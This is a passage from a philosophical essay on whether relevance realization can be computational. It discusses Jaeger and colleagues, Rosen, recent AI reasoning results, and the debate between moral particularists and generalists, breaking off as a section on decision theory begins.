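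The philosopher Richard Samuels gave a different reply in 2010, which Sprevak (2010) summarises in *Computation and cognitive science Introduction*. Samuels argued that rival accounts of the mind explain sensitivity to relevance no better than classical computation does, and perhaps worse. Cognitive scientists had made more progress on vision and movement than on reasoning, but Samuels thought this was because reasoning is harder to test. An experimenter can control what reaches the eye much more easily than what a person remembers.

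This is a good reason not to abandon computation for a rival that has the same problem, but it doesn't show that a computational account will succeed. In a later chapter, *Classical Computational Models*, Samuels still describes relevance as a genuine concern for researchers who build such models, unlike several other objections they can more easily set aside.

### The argument from large worlds

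Fodor's target was computation over sentence-like symbols. Jaeger and colleagues object to every kind of algorithm, including neural networks. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Algorithms work only in small worlds, because their rules fix in advance what can count as a state or a move.
2. Organisms live in a large world.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the features of a large world that may become relevant.
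4. An algorithm that chose which features to search would need a search space of its own. Another algorithm would have to choose that space, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do realize relevance.
6. Therefore, the process by which they do so is not an algorithm.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose work they draw on, gives an example that helps with the third premise. He asks for a list of all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty from a window. Any list leaves out further uses, some of which depend on objects not yet invented.

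Jaeger and colleagues argue that even if a program stored several ways of framing a problem and chose among them, it would still be working within a frame supplied by the programmer, because the stored frames and the rules for choosing would make up one larger frame.

They accept that a program can imitate relevance realization, and that such imitations can be useful, but deny that any program could capture the process completely. They compare this limit with Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. They ask why anyone should expect to formalise the world if mathematicians cannot completely formalise mathematics.

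The comparison gives their conclusion little support. Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from a given set of axioms, and it doesn't imply that mathematicians find proofs by means other than computation. Samuels makes the related point that attempts to use the theorem against computational theories of mind depend on doubtful assumptions about human powers, such as an ability to see whether any given theory is consistent.

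### How an organism gets its goals

Jaeger and colleagues offer an alternative that begins with how living things make themselves. A cell produces the enzymes that run its chemistry. These enzymes help build the membrane that holds the cell together, and the membrane lets in the materials the cell uses to make more enzymes. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

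A cell that stops producing itself dies. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that every organism has at least one intrinsic goal (one that arises from its own organisation), which is to stay alive. A chess program, by contrast, pursues checkmate only because somebody designed it to. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that motivation comes from the possibility of dying, since a system that can't be damaged has no reason of its own to act.

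To pursue a goal, an organism must anticipate the results of its actions, but it can do this without conscious thought or a picture of the future. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and then swims off in a roughly random direction. Its chemistry compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising.

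Suppose a bacterium can swim only up or down a sugar gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and is equally likely to go either way after each tumble. If its upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average and its downward runs 0.8 seconds, they cover an average of 24 and 16 micrometres. Its net progress is about 4 micrometres a second, so in a minute it moves more than a hundred times its own length towards the sugar without having to work out where the sugar is.

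The bacterium anticipates a benefit when it swims towards sugar, because this habit helped its ancestors survive. The habit can still go wrong if there is a toxin in the same direction, because the goals of feeding and avoiding harm then conflict.

Acting also changes the situation. When many bacteria eat the sugar around them, they create a new gradient at the edge of the crowd, which they then follow outwards. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the affordances of its surroundings shape one another. Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance realization is this continuing adjustment, both within a lifetime and over generations. They think evolution produces new affordances and goals that nobody could have specified beforehand.

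This explains well why sugar matters to a bacterium and not to a camera that films it. But the bacterium is a poor example of selection without an algorithm, because its response is roughly "if there is more food than a moment ago, tumble less often", and a programmer could write that rule in a few lines. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the program lacks a cell that makes itself, and so lacks a goal of its own. That affects what the rule is for, but the rule picks out the same feature of the water in both cases.

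### Rosen's circle

Jaeger and colleagues find further support in the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described organisms as sets of processes that make one another. Metabolism, f, turns raw materials, a, into products, b. A repair process, Φ, uses those products to replace the metabolism as it wears out. A further process, β, replaces the repair process:

f(a) = b

Φ(b) = f

β(f) = Φ

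Something now has to make β, and adding another process to do so would start a regress. Rosen showed that the system needs no further process if different repair processes would always make different metabolisms out of b. In that case, b and f together determine which repair process Φ must be, so b can serve as β. Raw materials still come from outside, but the system makes all of its own processes.

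In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that no program could model such a system completely. Each process in it depends on the others for its definition, but he thought a program had to build the whole from parts that can be specified separately. Jaeger and colleagues describe this reasoning as mathematically rigorous.

In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that Rosen's proof was wrong, partly because some of its central notions were poorly defined. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, defended it the following year. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote Rosen's circle of processes in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can compute. They concluded that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating the circle, though they allowed that a richer definition of life might create one.

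Circular definitions are common in computing. Suppose a company earns 110 before paying its manager a bonus, and the bonus is 10% of what remains after it has been paid. The bonus and the remainder then depend on each other. A program can start with a bonus of 0 and recalculate repeatedly, getting 11, 9.9, 10.01, 9.999 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 10. Rosen's circle is more complicated, since it contains processes and not just numbers, but circularity alone doesn't make it impossible to compute.

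Jaeger and colleagues accept the result of Mossio, Longo and Stewart, but reply that the simulation only calculates in a circle, while the parts of a cell physically build one another, and none of them could start without the rest. They add that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". This is a significant concession, because someone can agree that a cell builds itself and a simulation of it doesn't, and still think that an algorithm describes how the cell selects its actions.

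One review of the paper by Jaeger and colleagues lists other computational models of Rosen's systems and criticizes the paper for considering only computation of the kind Turing described. The review proposes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it computes things no Turing machine could. But this claim needs evidence of a living process that does so. A network of ordinary computers doesn't, because a single Turing machine can simulate the whole network, only more slowly.

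### Whether the premises hold

The claim that algorithms work only in small worlds can mean that a program has a fixed set of possible states, or that it can respond only to a fixed list of things in the world. The first is true, but it doesn't imply the second. For example, a camera that takes black-and-white pictures with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has a fixed set of possible pictures. Its designers can define that set in one sentence, but the number of pictures in it has about 2.4 million digits, and they include pictures of animals that haven't evolved yet. Similarly, an eye has a limited number of receptors, but this doesn't confine its owner to a small world.

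Kauffman is probably right that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but this doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds unlisted uses. A program that represents the screwdriver's length and stiffness could calculate that it would hold a window open, even if no programmer had thought of windows. Spam filters similarly catch messages written after they were trained.

Jaeger and colleagues could say that somebody chose to represent length and stiffness, or chose the learning rule, so the program remains within its original frame. But a brain also has a particular structure at any moment, and that structure influences how experience will change it. If a fixed way of changing counts as a frame, brains seem to have one too, and if it doesn't, a program that learns can leave its original frame. Either way, we need a further reason to think that only organisms can leave their frames.

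The regress of search spaces has the same structure as the regress of little men in the head. Samuels explains that computational theorists stop the regress of little men by breaking the task into steps so simple that they require no intelligence.

Selection can stop in the same way. Newborn babies tend to turn towards patterns that resemble faces, without first choosing faces from a list of things worth looking at. Evolution supplied this tendency, and babies learn much else from the people they look at. A programmer or a training process can give a machine a comparable starting point. That starting point comes from outside the machine, but the bacterium didn't choose its genes either. Jaeger and colleagues themselves call the bacterium's response an "evolved automatism".

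This reply shows only that an algorithm can select features without an endless series of earlier selections. It may still select the wrong ones if it has a bad starting point. R2D1's designers also stopped the regress by giving the robot a method, but the method did not work.

### What counts as a computer

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper on relevance realization, have defended calling the brain a computer. In *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), they distinguish two uses of the word. They argue that the brain is literally a computer as computer scientists use the term, which covers any physical machinery that could in theory compute whatever is computable. Outside computer science, people usually mean a human-made device that processes its inputs one step after another, which the brain isn't and doesn't much resemble.

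They recommend that researchers say which definition they are using. Their paper doesn't address the regress or large worlds, so it can't refute Jaeger and colleagues. It does show that someone can help develop the theory of relevance realization without concluding that the brain does something beyond computation. Jaeger and colleagues define algorithms in terms of Turing machines, so they can't base their argument on the many differences between a brain and a laptop.

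Being a computer is also different from behaving in a way that a computer could model. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, illustrate the difference with the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close a valve, which slows the engine. Engineers can calculate the motion of the weights, but most people would say that the governor isn't calculating anything.

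Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that living things must respond consistently to stay alive, and that computational models describe exactly this kind of consistent response. They think living things may also use some process that no algorithm captures, but they expect its role to be small, because too much disruption would destroy the organism.

An abstract description of a system can leave out physical details that affect its behaviour. In one example, researchers used artificial evolution to design circuits on a chip that guided a robot by sight. The circuits worked, but they did worse when the researchers moved them to another chip, or even to another part of the same one, because they relied on electrical quirks of that particular piece of hardware. Researchers also wrote algorithms that should have been equivalent, but these did not produce the same behaviour.

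If brains use their materials in this way, a simple program that ignores those details may fail to select what a brain would. That failure would show that a neat rule-based account can miss much of what determines the selection. It wouldn't show that selection is non-computational, since a more detailed simulation might succeed.

A simulation can carry out some processes but not others. A simulated calculator gives real answers, but a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulation of hunger may not make anything hungry. Selecting relevant facts is more like calculating. If a program directs a robot's attention to the bomb in time to save the battery, it has found the relevant fact, however different the robot is from an animal.

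### Choosing which variables to consider

Jaeger and colleagues object that formal methods don't explain how a model gets its variables. Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman worked on part of this problem in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* (2015). They assume that a person has a large model of what causes what, and that using all of it would take too much effort. The person therefore needs a smaller model that has only some of the variables and gives nearly the same answers with less effort.

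Suppose a plant has a 90% chance of dying if nobody waters it, and pests independently kill 4% of plants. For an unwatered plant, a model that includes pests gives a 90.4% chance of death. Leaving pests out changes the estimate by only 0.4 percentage points, so they will rarely be worth considering. For a watered plant, the model without pests gives a 0% chance of death, and the model with pests gives 4%. Including pests changes this estimate ten times as much, even though they are equally common in both cases.

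Icard and Goodman suggest that reducing computation in this way could explain why people often neglect alternative causes when they predict an effect. On this view, leaving out a real cause can be a sensible way to limit computation as well as a mistake. Their proposal also gives a precise sense in which an algorithm can frame a question, since choosing the variables is part of the calculation.

But the full model already includes the pests, so the proposal explains how someone might ignore a cause they know about, not how they came to think of pests as a cause of death. As with the mazes, comparing every small model with the full one would take more work than using the full one. An agent could avoid this by learning which variables usually matter for a kind of question, such as "why did a watered plant die?", and starting with those. This approach would depend on the next question resembling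 earlier ones.

### What machines can do

Jaeger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that algorithms "cannot identify or solve problems that are not precoded (explicitly or implicitly)". Some AI systems from late 2026 provide a test of this claim.

In September 2026, *Realize What Matters* introduced R3CON, a system that applies ideas from relevance realization to how a language model reads large collections of documents. One example task is to count the people Dracula killed in England and on the voyage there, using the letters, diaries and newspaper reports that make up Bram Stoker's novel. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the wheel of a ship. This hardly seems relevant to Dracula on its own, but the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his own hands to the wheel, and other entries describe a tall, pale stranger on board who matches later descriptions of Dracula.

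In R3CON, a language model notes what each document contributes to the task. In a second round, the model rereads each document along with its notes on the others, so a detail that seemed unimportant can become relevant. It doesn't see its previous note on the document it's rereading, because that note might bias it towards its first impression. The model then designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with their causes, and fills it in from the documents. Finally, a coding agent uses the notes and the table to answer the question.

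R3CON found all 13 victims, while the nine other systems tested all missed the connection between Dracula and the deaths on the ship. One of them had dropped the deaths from its memory before it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board. On two sets of questions about large collections of real documents, R3CON beat the strongest other system by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

These results are evidence against the idea that an algorithm can respond only to features someone has listed for it. Nobody listed ropes, wheels or pale strangers for the model, and it also handled facts that matter only in combination.

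However, R3CON reads all its documents instead of ignoring most of them. It reads each one twice to make notes and once more to fill in the table, so 100 documents require 300 readings. This is much closer to what R2D1 does than to what a person does when making a snack. It works because reading takes few resources and there is no urgent deadline. The people who set the task also supplied the goal, and the documents contained the answer.

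The language model inside the system comes closer to ignoring things without examining them. The main version has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but only about 3 billion are active at a time. In models of this type, a small trained component selects which parts to run. Parameters aren't facts, so this doesn't solve the relevance problem, but it shows that an algorithm can leave most of its parts idle without first running them to see whether they would help.

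A more striking case comes from 3-SAT, the mathematical problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can meet a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to be met. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Computer scientists had long known methods faster than trying every combination, but many assumed that the time required must still grow exponentially, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of it that came from AI. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), without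 human input.

In one sense, this was a small world, because the problem and the test of success were exact. But nobody could have given the model a list of helpful ideas, since experts had not found them. The model had to pick out useful ideas from a vast range of possible ones. It's hard to see how the solution could have been explicitly coded in advance.

Jaeger and colleagues could say that the discovery was *implicitly* precoded in the model's training and rules. If this means only that the training and rules made the discovery possible, it's true, but a mathematician's education and brain also make discoveries possible. To give the claim content, they would need to name a kind of problem that a program could not solve even in this way. So far, they say that something always escapes formalisation, but they haven't identified a task on which a program would do worse as a result.

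Other evidence suggests that machines still select relevant facts less reliably than these successes might imply. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

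A model that gets a question right but fails a close variant may be failing to ignore irrelevant details. But occasional random errors could have a similar effect. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, its chance of getting five in a row would also be about 86%. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the models failed more often when the wording changed than when they were given the same question again.

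Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. In many of the failures, then, the model may have misread the picture before it had to decide which facts mattered. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail at ordinary tasks. It does show that even the best of these models can be unreliable on questions that people find easy. Someone relying on one of them to notice a bomb would want to know about its worst performance as well as its best.

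### Selecting facts and having goals

Selecting relevant facts requires a goal, but someone else can supply it. A detective may find the decisive evidence in a case without caring who wins, and R3CON can find Dracula's victims without having any interest in them. Jaeger and colleagues think that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything. This may be true, but such a system can still select what is relevant to someone else.

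An organism can also have goals of its own and still select relevant facts badly. Moths that circle a lamp until they are exhausted make and maintain themselves, but they respond to a light that does them no good. Dennett's R1 was designed to fend for itself, and it was trying to save its own energy supply, a battery. If survival had been its own goal, it would have had more at stake, but it would have been no better at working out that the bomb would move with the wagon.

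*The Resilience of Computationalism* is useful for assessing arguments that computation can't account for some feature of the mind. Defenders of computation can question whether the feature is real or whether it is part of cognition. Intrinsic goals seem real, but they may belong in an account of what it is to be alive, or to care about something, rather than in an account of how an agent finds the facts that bear on its goals.

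Having one's own goals could matter more when nobody has settled what the goal is. A detective deciding whether to stay in the job, for example, can't get the answer from a client. A machine asked for advice might pick out useful considerations, but it would need some idea of what the detective cares about.

Self-maintenance doesn't settle the matter either. The detective could survive in many different jobs, and people sometimes risk their lives for things they value more than survival. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands how the basic norm of staying alive connects to other norms. They explain how a living thing comes to have something at stake, but say much less about how a person with several things at stake works out which should count.

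## Whether principles can say which facts are reasons

The facts people consider are not always the ones that should count. Dennett's robot R1 failed to consider a reason to leave the wagon alone. People also make the opposite mistake and act on a fact that is no reason. In an example from Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Reasons* (1993), someone plans to return a book to a friend because the friend lent it. That is normally a good reason, but the borrower then discovers that the friend stole the book from a library. The borrower now has a reason to take the book to the library, and Dancy thinks the loan is no longer any reason to return it to the friend.

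Moral philosophers disagree about whether general principles can capture such differences. Generalists think that moral thought depends on principles, and particularists such as Dancy deny it. (Chisholm uses "particularist" differently, for people who start from cases when they ask what we know.) The principles may be absolute or contributory. If the principle against breaking promises is absolute, breaking one is always wrong, whatever the reasons for doing so. If it is contributory, the fact that an act breaks a promise always counts against it, but other facts may outweigh this. The stolen book is a problem even for contributory principles, because having borrowed it seems to be no reason at all to return it to the lender.

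### Seeing what a situation calls for

Aristotle held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says it is hard to specify how angry to be, with whom and for how long. The answer lies in the particular facts, and "judgment depends on perception". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge quote this line in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Although they are generalists, they think it reasonable to call Aristotle the forefather of particularism.

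Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to serve a healthy dinner than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. He thinks young people can be good at geometry but not yet wise, because particulars become familiar through experience. He compares good judgment in cases lawmakers did not foresee to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. But he also thinks some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong, and scholars still argue over whether he was a particularist.

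David Wiggins developed Aristotle's view in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, a paper of 1975–76 that was later reprinted (Wiggins, 1980). He distinguishes a means that brings about a settled end, such as a cloak for someone who wants to get warm, from something that is itself part of achieving the end. The second kind is harder to find, because a person who wants to live well must also work out what living well would be. Wiggins thought that no closed and consistent system could contain all the concerns that people bring to such questions. On his account, the wisest person brings to a decision as many of the relevant concerns and facts as its importance warrants.

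McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, took the argument further by claiming that the virtues are really one ability to see what situations require. His reason is that a kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness, and this takes more than being gentle with people's feelings. Sometimes one person will be upset, but the fact that matters is someone else's right, and a kind person has to recognise that too.

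McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend, together with the fact that the friend needs comfort, explains the act. But if the person had also promised the host to come, that fact and another concern could have led to a different act. According to McDowell, a person's idea of how to live is revealed by which of these facts they see as salient.

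McDowell takes this use of "salient" from Wiggins, and it is narrower than the ordinary one. A flashing advertisement is salient in the ordinary sense because it stands out to almost everybody. A fact is salient in McDowell's sense if the person sees it as a reason that silences the others. At that moment, a brave rescuer does not see the danger as a reason to leave at all, so the rescuer does not weigh it against the victim's life. Someone who has to fight the urge to run shows self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from courage.

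McDowell doubts that anyone could write such an outlook down as a set of rules. However carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, even to that person. The outlook would then not be codifiable, meaning that no set of general principles could settle every case without further judgment.

McDowell presents this as something that should be obvious to an unprejudiced reader, and spends more effort attacking the assumption that people can be consistent only by following a formula. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to "add 2" reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, believing that he is still doing the same thing. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the right understanding of the instruction and the wrong one. We are confident that other people won't do this, and McDowell thinks our confidence rests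 on a shared sense of what is similar to what.

This argument removes an objection to uncodifiability but gives little evidence for uncodifiability itself, since there is a formula for adding 2. McKeever and Ridge observe that if the argument supports particularism, it supports it wherever people apply concepts or reason. Kant's followers would have little to worry about if the basic principle of his ethics turned out to be no worse off than a basic rule of logic.

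McDowell's account also doesn't solve the relevance problem, because it starts with the potentially relevant facts already gathered. In its first stage, the person's idea of how to live interacts with knowledge of all the facts that could give a virtuous person a reason, and one fact comes to the foreground. In the second, that fact combines with a concern to explain the act. An agent that had to gather all those facts first would be in the same position as R2D1. McDowell could fairly answer that he is setting out what makes an act reasonable, which need not be how the person arrived at it. He says that people often act for reasons they did not think out beforehand. But another account would then be needed to explain how they pick out the right facts.

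### A reason in one case and not in another

Dancy's case against principles starts from the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he gives the example of something that looks red. Normally this is a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who believes they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The same can happen with reasons for action. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy sees no cause to expect moral reasons to be different.

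It is more natural to say that the theft cancels the reason to return the book to the friend than to say, as a generalist could, that the loan still counts a little but the library's claim outweighs it. A case from Plato's *Republic* suggests why. A man borrows weapons from a friend, who goes mad and asks for them back. The man should not hand them over now, but he still owes them and should return them if the friend recovers, so the danger outweighs the loan without cancelling it. The borrower of the stolen book does not owe it to the friend now and will not owe it next week either.

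Dancy distinguishes the fact that favours an act from facts that affect whether, and how strongly, it does. The fact that the friend lent the book favours returning it. The friend's right to lend it is an enabling condition, without which the loan would not be a reason. The reason is stronger if the friend needs the book for an exam tomorrow, and weaker if the friend has a second copy.

Generalists can try to build these conditions into the principle. They might say the real reason to return the book is that the friend lent it, had a right to lend it, and will not use it to hurt anyone. Each counterexample then adds another condition. Dancy objects that the resulting set of conditions guarantees that it contains a reason, but is not itself a reason. If someone asks the borrower why they are returning the book, "my friend lent it to me" is a complete answer, even though it leaves out the friend's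 right to lend it. Some philosophers would rather count the whole collection of facts as the reason, but McKeever and Ridge note in their entry that the same reason would then hardly ever occur twice.

The distinction matters less to someone trying to find the relevant facts. The theft isn't a reason to return the book to the friend, and it may not be a reason against it, but a borrower who fails to notice the theft will take the book to the wrong place. Under the decision-theoretic definition, the theft is relevant whether it favours an act or only affects something else that does.

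### Whether the exceptions follow a pattern

What a fact counts for can vary from case to case and still follow a rule. The lamp in the earlier example lights when exactly one of its two switches is up. Putting the left switch up turns the lamp on if the right switch is down and off if the right switch is up, so the effect depends entirely on context, but this one rule covers every case. Similarly, McKeever and Ridge point out that Kant can let the same fact count in one case and not in another. The fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act and the happiness are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

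Holism therefore does not imply particularism. Dancy replies that if reasons depend on context in this way, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents", and moral philosophers would have no good reason to look for them. That seems too strong. The rule for the lamp is not an accident, because the wiring explains it. Whether something similar explains how reasons vary depends on what makes acts right or wrong, which philosophers disagree about.

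McKeever and Ridge also argue for principles by pointing out that people with practical wisdom can judge new cases reliably. They argue that this would be hard to explain unless a limited number of facts can be reasons, and a limited number of conditions can enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Someone who could judge well in every new situation would need at least an implicit grasp of all these facts and conditions and how they interact.

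The argument is stronger for this ideal judge than for real people. Some critics reply that practical wisdom is a wide-ranging skill, but one that may fail in completely new circumstances. Others deny that a person must rule out every possible exception before knowing what to do. Pinker objected to Fodor on similar grounds. But even a fallible skill needs some regularity to work with, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition suggest.

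### Learning from examples

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that particularists cannot explain how anyone learns what "right" and "wrong" mean. They begin with someone who judges an act wrong after learning that it involved breaking a promise. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then returns to the first judgment after learning that many more people died as a result. Moral judgments therefore change as people learn ordinary facts about an act.

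Tsu (2012) sets out their argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People hear "right" and "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts and then apply the words to new ones. If right acts had nothing in common at the level of ordinary facts, the examples would not help with the next case. Suppose that cases differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the lender owned the thing and whether anyone will get hurt, which makes 1,024 kinds of case. A learner who knows the right answer for 100 of them but has no pattern to go on can only guess at the other 924.

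Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not require the pattern to be simple. Things that share only a family resemblance can all satisfy a single condition if it contains an "or". In the earlier example of things with the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each has B or D. Anyone can invent such a condition after seeing all the members, so it is useful only if it also picks out new ones correctly.

Tsu, who defends particularism against this argument, reports a difficulty that Jay Garfield raised. If the pattern is short and clear, it is odd that nobody has stated it. If it is enormously complicated, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people with limited minds pick it up from a few examples. They can answer that people follow many patterns they cannot state, as speakers do with grammar, but this shows only that such a pattern is possible.

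McDowell had made a related point about teaching. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and says something about why, and the pupil can then handle new cases. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be no less remarkable if the pupil did it by guessing a universal formula from the same few cases. He prefers to say that, among people with a common human nature and way of life, such teaching changes which similarities a pupil is sensitive to.

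Tsu illustrates this with an adult who dances in colourful costumes in front of elderly parents, an act of filial piety in Chinese tradition. An outsider could watch several performances and see what they had in common, but still not understand why they were pious or which other acts would be. The outsider needs to learn how people who use the term "filial piety" see such acts.

People can often judge a new case by its similarity to cases they have already learned. Suppose someone knows that a borrowed umbrella should go back to its owner, that the stolen book should go to the library, and that the weapons should be kept until their owner recovers. This person has also borrowed a car, and its owner turns up drunk and asks for the keys. The case is most like that of the weapons, so the borrower can conclude, without a stated principle about cars or alcohol, that they should keep the keys tonight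 and return them in the morning.

But a generalist can say how the two cases are similar. In both, the owner would be likely to hurt someone if the borrower gave the thing back now. And the comparison works only if the borrower gives that feature more weight than the others. An umbrella and a car both keep off the rain, and both owners want to get home. If every feature had equal weight, the car could easily seem most similar to the umbrella.

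Tsu says that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to supply a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people call both of them jade, and whether the two count as alike depends on what someone compares. The particularist needs to supply a measure too. With one, a program could match each of the 1,024 kinds of case to the nearest known example and give a definite answer. Those answers would form a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith require, though perhaps not one that anybody could state as a principle. Most of the work would be in choosing the measure, which means deciding which features are relevant and how relevant each one is.

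The difficulty may not be special to morality. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that more general factors can explain why the acts an evaluative word covers seem to share no descriptive pattern. If so, the apparent lack of a pattern is weak evidence that moral judgment works differently from other kinds of judgment.

### Rules that other rules can cancel

Generalists can also accept principles that have exceptions. Horty (2012) bases a theory of reasons on default logic, which Raymond Reiter used for the narrow frame problem. On Horty's theory, a reason is a fact that triggers a default rule.

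Four rules are enough for the cases of borrowing:

1. If someone lent you a thing, return it to them.
2. If the lender had stolen the thing, rule 1 does not apply.
3. If a thing was stolen, return it to the person or institution it was stolen from.
4. If someone is likely to hurt people with a thing, keep it from them for now. This rule is stronger than rule 1.

| What the borrower knows | Rule 1 | What to do |
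|---|---|---|
| A friend lent the book | Applies | Return it to the friend |
| The friend had stolen it from a library | Cancelled by rule 2 | Take it to the library |
| A friend lent weapons and has gone mad | Applies, but rule 4 is stronger | Keep them for now |
| The friend with the weapons has recovered | Applies | Return them to the friend |

In the second row, the loan is no reason to return the book to the friend, because rule 2 stops rule 1 from applying. In the third row, the loan is still a reason, but the danger outweighs it. Written rules can therefore reproduce Dancy's distinction between cancelling a reason and outweighing it, and under such rules the same fact can be a reason in one case and not in another.

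A particularist can answer that somebody with good judgment had to write the four rules, and that the list will never be complete. Suppose the library had seized the book from a family during a war, and the friend was a member of that family. Rule 3 then gives the wrong answer. Someone could add a fifth rule, but it would have exceptions too. Nobody has shown whether the list of exceptions ends. For now, a supporter of defaults can claim that rules handle many cases correctly, but not that they make judgment unnecessary.

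Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept principles of this kind. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in privileged conditions, which leaves room for games where bluffing is part of the fun. Such defaults also help with an awkward result of holism. If any fact could be a reason in the right context, a promise seems to have no special standing compared with the colour of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge say this flattens the moral landscape. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), however, they argue that defaults do not solve this problem for the particularist.

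Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, looks at what such defaults would depend on. If a default reason is one that counts in normal conditions, "normal" can't just mean "usual", because how often a reason counts depends on what the world happens to be like, and no theory of reasons should try to settle that. Väyrynen concludes that generalists can use default reasons just as well as particularists can.

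### Principles as guides to attention

A principle can explain what makes acts right without being much use to someone deciding what to do. McKeever and Ridge compare "buy low and sell high", which may define success on the stock market, with "have a diversified portfolio", which an investor can follow. Someone who wants to know which facts to look for needs a principle they can follow, which can be useful even if it has exceptions.

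The rule about returning borrowed things saves a great deal of attention, because the borrower does not have to investigate every lender. Suppose one lent book in a thousand is stolen, checking takes 1 unit of effort, and returning a stolen book to the thief is as bad as losing 50 units. Always checking would save only 0.05 units per book on average, which is less than the effort it takes. But if the book has a library stamp in it, the chance of theft might be one in ten, and checking would save 5 units on average, which is more than the effort it takes. A borrower who knows that theft cancels the reason to return a book also knows why the stamp is a reason to check.

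A default about moral reasons has the same limit as a default about what an action leaves unchanged. The borrower can use it to decide what to do until an exception turns up, but it does not help them notice the exception. They may never open the book and see the stamp, or they may see it while thinking about something else. Rule 2 could also mention the stamp, but a thief might tear out the stamped page, and the borrower would then have to notice the torn edge.

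Particularists can agree with much of this. In Dancy's encyclopedia entry, an experienced person who has seen a fact matter in one case checks whether it matters in the next, but should not assume that it must. Dancy even allows that people sometimes could not find the right answer without thinking about other cases. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross listed duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and thought that each of them always counts. His list would be useful to both particularists and their opponents as a reminder of what to look out for.

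If McDowell is right that a good outlook cannot be codified, then no set of principles can replace judgment. But judgment might still be explainable, and an algorithm might still imitate it, because an algorithm need not use moral principles. The program that matched new cases to old ones had none. McDowell's claim also doesn't explain how a good person comes to notice a friend's trouble in the middle of a party. He describes what such a person sees, but leaves open what in the person's mind led them to notice it.

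Vervaeke and Ferraro draw on Aristotle in their account of wisdom, but their argument against a theory of relevance depends on which classes of things a science can study. The argument of Jaeger and colleagues depends on what algorithms can do. Neither argument depends on whether moral principles have exceptions, so a generalist could accept relevance realization as an account of how people come to notice the facts that their principles are about. A particularist needs such an account at least as much, because they have fewer principles to guide the search.

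## Framing, deliberation and practical wisdom

Someone who has noticed the facts that matter still has to decide what to do about them. Decision theory is the standard account of how to do that well. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, the agent needs a table of the acts it could choose, the possible states of the world, and the outcome of each act in each state. It also needs a probability for every state and a value for every outcome. The best act is the one with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Supporters of relevance realization claim that relevance realization produces the table.

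### A job offer in another city

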